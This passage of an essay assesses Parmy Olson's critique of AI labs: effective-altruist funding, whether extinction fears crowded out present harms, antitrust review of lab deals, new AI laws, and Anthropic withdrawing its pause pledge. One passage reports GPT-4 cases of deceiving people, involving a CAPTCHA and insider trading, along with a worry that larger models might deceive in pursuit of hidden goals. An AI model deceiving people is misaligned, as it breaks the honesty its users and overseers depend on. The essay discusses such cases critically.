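The movement's ties to Anthropic are closer. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led its first investment round, which raised $124 million. Salon (2024) quotes him calling AGI "by far the biggest risk" of the century. Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent effective altruist later convicted of fraud, led the next round, which raised $580 million. Several early employees came from the movement, and Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, joined the company in 2025.

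These wealthy, safety-minded investors helped start the labs and gave them a source of money other than Big Tech, which Olson's argument implies they badly needed. But the sums were too small, and the labs then needed Big Tech's money to keep going. The grant to OpenAI was 3% of Microsoft's first investment. Anthropic's two early rounds came to $704 million, while Google and Amazon put in $3.3 billion in 2023, almost five times as much.

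Much AI safety research may soon depend on fortunes made at the labs it is supposed to examine. Pirate Wires expects the new AI multimillionaires to give on a scale equal to "10 Andrew Carnegies" through effective altruist organisations such as Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Olson's complaint about corporate money in universities would then apply to safety research too, and it would be a stronger objection than her claim that safety donors leave ethics groups short of money.

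### Did talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Olson told Hendrix that critics such as Gebru and Mitchell had been loud for the first eight or nine months after ChatGPT came out and had since lost some traction, though she allowed that this might be her own filter bubble. By her dating, the ethics researchers were loudest when talk of extinction was at its height. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so the period she described ran until about August 2023 and included both the March open letter calling for a pause in AI development and the May statement on extinction risk.

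Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, explains that attention to safety could reduce attention to ethics if the public has a fixed amount of attention for AI's dangers. But fear of extinction may also make people take AI's dangers more seriously in general, and some of that concern may extend to bias and privacy. Häggström, a mathematician who mainly sympathizes with the safety side, cites two preliminary studies. Grunewald (2023) looked at searches, social media followers, policy and grants after the spring of 2023, and found that attention and resources for AI ethics had grown. Friedrich (2023) found in an experiment that people who had first read about AI safety concerns showed more support for dealing with ethics problems.

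Grunewald found one exception, copyright, which is the subject Hiltzik names. After he controlled for general interest in AI, greater interest in extinction went with somewhat less interest in copyright, though searches about copyright still rose over the period. He could not rule out other causes for any of these changes, and search data are weak evidence of what ministers and officials have time for.

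The case that existential risk crowded out present harms is stronger in policy. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* notes that American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list societal collapse among AI's risks. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, rights and fairness. But Biden's executive order, signed days before the summit, also dealt with bias, privacy, fraud and lost jobs. Extinction had joined the policy agenda, though the evidence does not show that governments dropped present harms as a result.

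Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, makes the opposite argument. He told the Guardian in 2024 that Big Tech had distracted the world from existential risk, and he too compared the companies with the tobacco industry. Tech leaders' public statements partly support him. Satya Nadella said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up". Mark Zuckerberg had called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and Jeff Bezos thought them overhyped. The warnings came mostly from the heads of the labs. This is awkward for Olson's view that the large companies have the real power, because most of their leaders were telling people not to worry about extinction.

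Fortune (2025) reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to Trump, also blames the safety movement, claiming that effective altruist billionaires have manufactured public distrust of AI through a "Doomer Industrial Complex". AlgorithmWatch, by contrast, thinks that fear of extinction protected the industry from regulation. Both effects may be real, which makes it hard to say that the warnings simply serve the companies.

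### The argument in 2026

By September 2026, both the warnings and the accusations of self-interest had grown much louder. Doctorow (2026), in *AI’s big beasts aren’t really scared of their products*, argues that the labs are afraid of each other. Customers can easily switch chatbots, so each lab has to keep spending on new models to retain them. An agreement to stop competing would end this but would be illegal, and Doctorow suggests that fear of superintelligence might persuade a government to permit it. Merchant (2026), in *The AI extinction narrative is winning out*, says that the labs' leaders have encouraged the extinction story and that Anthropic and OpenAI stand to profit from it.

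Doctorow identifies a plausible motive, but a lab's leaders could want relief from competition and also fear what they are building. Merchant's argument about profit doesn't depend on them lying about that fear.

Both writers also treat the danger mainly as a story, although there was already some evidence for it by 2024. Häggström, writing that year, points to two much-discussed cases in which OpenAI's GPT-4 showed signs of being able to deceive people. One involved a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots, and the other involved insider trading. He calls the cases "isolated and relatively harmless", but worries that a larger model might learn to deceive more widely in pursuit of a hidden goal. He grants that nearly every part of the argument is uncertain.

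Olson's complaint depends on a division between AI's present harms and its future dangers. These two cases blur that division, because a model that can deceive people is a problem for both ethics and safety researchers. Two cases cannot show, however, that AI will cause human extinction.

How seriously to take AI's future dangers depends partly on how capable the technology will become. Hiltzik's main criticism of *Supremacy* is that Olson is "overly captivated" by AI's potential and slow to ask whether it might go unrealized. He was right that she gives little space to the long history of AI hype, but her enthusiasm for the technology has held up better than his doubt.

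## Weak accountability, antitrust law and whether more competition would make AI safer

Olson has explicitly backed two remedies, European regulation of AI and a breakup of Google. Elsewhere she mostly criticises without saying what should be done. In her digest of the book, she complains that OpenAI and DeepMind keep their training data and methods secret, so independent researchers can hardly check the models for harm, but she proposes no law to open them up. In her column on Inflection, which Advisor Perspectives reprinted, she accuses Big Tech of absorbing innovation "right under the noses of regulators" and ends by guessing that regulators will take note. In *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule* (Olson, 2025), she reports that Rishi Sunak, who organised the first AI Safety Summit as Britain's prime minister, now thinks "the right thing to do here is not to regulate", since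 the labs volunteer their models for testing. She clearly disagrees with him, though which rules she would want is less clear.

### How a hire-and-license deal escapes merger review

American companies must notify the government before a large purchase of shares or assets, then wait while officials decide whether to object. Hiring people doesn't count as such a purchase, and a licence usually doesn't either if the startup remains free to license the same technology to others. A large company can therefore get most of what it wants from an AI lab without filing anything. Microsoft paid Inflection $650 million in licensing fees, according to *Big AI's 'reverse acqui-hire' deals get more scrutiny* (Meyer, 2024). In June 2024, Amazon made a similar deal with a startup called Adept, hiring its chief executive and licensing its technology.

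The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate a deal even if the companies didn't report it, and it asked questions about both of these deals. By then the staff had moved, and a court can't order engineers to return to their old employer the way it can order a company to sell a subsidiary.

British law is broader, because part of a business can count as an "enterprise" that a buyer takes over. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that Inflection's team and its know-how met that definition, but it did not stop any of the four deals listed here.

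| Deal | CMA decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024: a merger, but allowed | Inflection was a weak competitor with few British users |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024: outside the merger rules | Anthropic's British sales and the companies' combined market share were too small |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024: outside the merger rules | Google had not gained "material influence" over Anthropic |
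| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025: outside the merger rules | Microsoft had had material influence since 2019 but had not moved on to control |

Material influence is the lowest level of control in British merger law. A company has it if it can sway another company's policy but not dictate it.

Olson's "sleight of hand" therefore explains less than she suggests, at least in Britain, where the authority was not misled by the form of the Inflection deal but allowed it anyway. Competition authorities assess whether a deal will deprive customers of a significant competitor, so they don't measure the harm of Microsoft absorbing a lab with a public-benefit purpose.

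The FTC's study of AI partnerships gives Olson more support. Lina Khan, the FTC's chair, wanted to know whether the deals let dominant firms "exert undue influence", as Intelligize's *AI* quotes her. According to White & Case's *Eyes on AI*, the staff's January 2025 report covered three cloud providers (Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft) and two AI developers (Anthropic and OpenAI). The staff found that the investors had obtained rights to be consulted and some rights of control, and that the labs had agreed to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services. Tech Policy Press' *Antitrust enforcement can deflate the AI bubble before the public pays* argues that such terms tie the labs to companies they might otherwise displace, and that regulators should make the companies unwind them. The FTC's staff did not go that far, and they did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

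American officials kept warning about AI competition after Khan left. In September 2025 they said they were ready to act against practices that could stifle it, according to PYMNTS's *US DOJ Signals Scrutiny of Antitrust Risks in AI Sector* (2025). The following month, AI users filed a class action over Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. *Can American Antitrust Law Keep Up With Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) cites the lawsuit among other cases.

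### The Google search ruling

The American government's case against Google's search business came closest to the breakup Olson wanted. Judge Amit Mehta found in August 2024 that Google had illegally monopolised search, and the Justice Department asked him to make the company sell its Chrome browser. A year later he refused, but he banned exclusive distribution contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. Google could still pay companies such as Apple to feature its search engine.

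Mehta wrote that "the emergence of GenAI changed the course of this case". He thought AI companies were better placed to compete with Google than any search company had been in decades. In *Don't expect AI to disrupt Google's monopoly on search*, Nylen replies that the new competitors are not truly independent. OpenAI relies on Microsoft's data centres, and Google owns part of Anthropic. She cites the law professor Tim Wu, who thinks judges and officials underestimate how actively monopolists defend themselves.

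Olson is closer to Mehta on this than her politics suggest. In her Keen On America interview, she called the AI search company Perplexity "real, viable competition" for Google. She could accept that AI threatens Google's search business and still object that Google can use its search profits to win in AI.

Selling Chrome would have done little to make DeepMind more independent, though. Corrigan (2025), in *AI Monopolies Are Coming. Now's the Time to Stop Them*, argued that losing the browser and sharing its data could stop Google from extending its search monopoly into AI. Google would still have owned DeepMind and paid for its chips. A court would have to separate the lab from Google to give it the independence Hassabis once sought, and nobody asked Mehta to do that.

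### AI laws since 2024

Olson overstated the lack of regulation when she wrote in 2024 that, apart from the EU's AI Act, "there are no laws regulating AI". China's rules on generative AI had taken effect in August 2023, and Colorado's governor had signed a law against discrimination by AI systems in May 2024.

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its rules apply in stages. Those for companies that make general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine these companies a year later. Rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

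Several American states have also passed AI safety laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that it will cover developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must report critical incidents within 72 hours or face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. An Illinois law takes effect the same day. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

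The labs' own ethics boards never provided an outside audit. The other duties are lighter. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, so it took in the equivalent of New York's maximum fine for a first violation about every eight minutes. The labs also write their own frameworks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that voluntary safety policies like Anthropic's became a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's act. California's law lets a lab weaken the promises in its framework as long as it publishes the new version and justifies the change.

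### Olson's forecast about Trump and Musk

Days after the 2024 election, Olson told Keen that she expected Trump to replace Biden's executive order with something similar, which she called "a contrarian view". Others expected him to leave AI companies alone. She thought he cared little about AI and would let Musk guide AI policy. She expected that companies would still have to check their models for safety, but that the rules on toxic content would be laxer, so chatbots would "say a lot of wild things".

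She was right about the wild things, as Musk's chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler in July 2025, but she was wrong about the safety checks. Biden had required developers of the most powerful models to share their test results with the government. In January 2025 Trump signed an order directing officials to remove barriers to AI development instead, and Musk left the government that May. A federal institute continued to test models, but only with the companies' consent. Nam's *An AI threat looms, and we are not prepared* points out that by April 2026 the administration was urging Congress to override state AI safety laws.

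Olson would have made a better forecast if she had applied her own theory to Musk. *Supremacy* describes men whose ideals gave way to money and competition, but she made an exception for him, although he owned an AI company.

### Accountability inside the labs

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation found they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about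 the firings had discouraged open disagreement. The Associated Press (2026) reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing what the researchers sent. But even by OpenAI's account, the company decides what its outside evaluators may learn and can fire employees who tell them more. California's whistleblower rules may not protect those employees, because the rules cover reports to public authorities and to people with responsibility inside the company, and METR is neither.

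Olson has also tried to measure how seriously labs take safety by counting staff. In Olson (2026), *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, she writes that spending on safety roles looks like "a rounding error" beside spending on making models more powerful. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives her totals: about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees. The count is rough because "safety" can mean anything from alignment research to content moderation. The differences between labs may matter more than the average. OpenAI reportedly had about 200 such people and xAI two or three. xAI belongs to Musk's SpaceX, so Google and Microsoft don't control the lab with the fewest safety staff.

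### Rivalry as the cause

Critics of antitrust action can use Olson's account to argue against her. Google held back its chatbots for years and hurried to release one only after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. A dominant company can delay a product with less risk of losing customers than a company with several close rivals. If competition weakens safety, keeping the next Inflection independent or splitting up Google would add to the problem by creating more competitors. An independent DeepMind would lose Google's advertising money and might have to release models faster to pay for its chips.

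Corrigan, a researcher at Georgetown University, argues the opposite, though much of his argument concerns innovation. He thinks that a less concentrated American industry might have found the cheaper methods of the Chinese lab DeepSeek first. Anyone who fears that AI is moving too fast would see that as a drawback. His better argument on safety is that a few very rich companies find it easier to shape or block regulation.

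*Antitrust and AI* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington think tank whose donors include large technology companies, denies that the incumbents are trying to stifle AI. It cites their investments in the technology, such as the $75 billion that Google set aside for 2025. But a company can invest heavily in a technology and still absorb the startups that might have competed with it.

### Anthropic, a lab without a Big Tech owner

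Anthropic is the hardest case for Olson's argument. Its founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it was putting speed and commerce ahead of safety. Google and Amazon have invested in it, but neither controls it. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, a Fortune article on the company's October 2026 stock-market filing, reports that a trust whose members may not directly hold company stock elects most of the board. The seven founders, through a company of their own, hold 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else.

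In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop developing a model if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. It withdrew that promise on February 24, 2026. Purnell's *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers* reports that the company will no longer delay potentially dangerous work if it believes it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* adds that the company now promises to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, and that Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously.

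Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, Shapero (2026) quotes the company as saying that if one careful developer paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company also said that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that Anthropic had hoped for, and that Washington now cared more about competitiveness.

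This reasoning is convenient for a company that was preparing to sell shares to the public, though it could also be correct. But Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and a promise to pause is only worth something if the company keeps it when pausing hurts the company. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by labs worthless.

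Earlier that February, Olson argued in *Anthropic's secret weapon is its cult of safety* that the company's sense of mission had become a commercial strength. Staff who agreed on the goal worked fast, and about 2,000 of them had launched more than 30 products and features in January. She wrote that the focus on safety had also made the models more honest, which attracted business customers. But Anthropic was raising $10 billion at a valuation of $350 billion, and she warned that the pressure to put growth first "will only intensify". Anthropic dropped the pledge within three weeks of her warning.

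Olson expected the pressure to come from investors, while Anthropic blamed competitors. Her column helps explain why the market would reward one kind of safety and not another. Customers notice when a chatbot invents facts, so a more honest one sells better. But they have little reason to pay extra for a promise to pause, because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

Anthropic kept some restraint. It released a powerful model called Mythos to selected organisations first, so that they could fix weaknesses in their software before attackers found them. In the same week that it changed its policy, it refused to drop its limits on military use of its models, although the Pentagon had threatened to force it to comply. Olson remained wary. She talked to developers at the company's London workshops for *Anthropic's Latest AIs Are Making Customers Uneasy* (Olson, 2026).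 According to Tangermann's *Anthropic Customers Creeped Out by Its Newest Models*, they worried about how much autonomy AI agents were getting and who would answer for mistakes. Anthropic's Cat Wu told Olson that the system was "incredibly secure" and that the company needed to communicate better.

Olson's defenders can reply that financial commitments may constrain a lab even if no larger company owns it. Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). At that quarter's rate of revenue, the company would need about 13 years to take in that much. Its revenue has been growing very quickly and the payments will be spread over time, but a company with such commitments cannot easily stop selling new models. Its suppliers include Google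 and Amazon, which are also investors in the company, and Google competes with it directly.

The reply is more convincing about future decisions than about the one in February 2026. The $895 billion figure dates from the autumn, so it can't by itself explain a decision made months earlier. Suppliers also have less power than owners, since they can insist on payment but can't appoint the board or order the release of a model. Dependence on Big Tech may make a pause harder, but rivalry seems to have come first in this case, because Anthropic took on these commitments to keep up with other labs.

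### Adding rivals or binding every lab

Olson's two remedies would affect a race between labs differently. A breakup of Google, a ban on hire-and-license deals or Corrigan's proposal for a public cloud would make it easier for other companies to compete. These measures might reduce Big Tech's power over the labs, but they would not help a cautious lab keep up with its rivals. Audits, incident reports and shared conditions for releasing a model would apply to every large developer, so a cautious lab would fall less far behind. Some antitrust measures could reduce an investor's power over a lab without creating another competitor. For example, regulators could limit the control rights that the FTC's staff found in cloud investments.

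Anthropic's excuse for dropping its pledge is therefore an argument for regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulators. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that transparency laws and controls on chip exports "are not enough". Anthropic also said that month that a slowdown might benefit the world if its global peers agreed and somebody could enforce it, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety rules and promised to support state laws until Congress passes those rules.

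The companies' lobbying is a better guide than their public statements. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses a leaked bill that Anthropic had drafted. He judged it "not clearly superior to passing nothing", because it would have overridden so much state law. Corrigan worries about this kind of influence, and it is a reason to care about the labs' power even if rivalry is what wears down their safety promises.

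American rules would also leave Chinese labs such as DeepSeek free to continue, which is why Anthropic made its support for a slowdown depend on what other countries did. The labs can't easily agree on a slowdown themselves, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products. A common limit would have to come from governments, but in 2026 the US administration was asking Congress to remove the limits that states had set.
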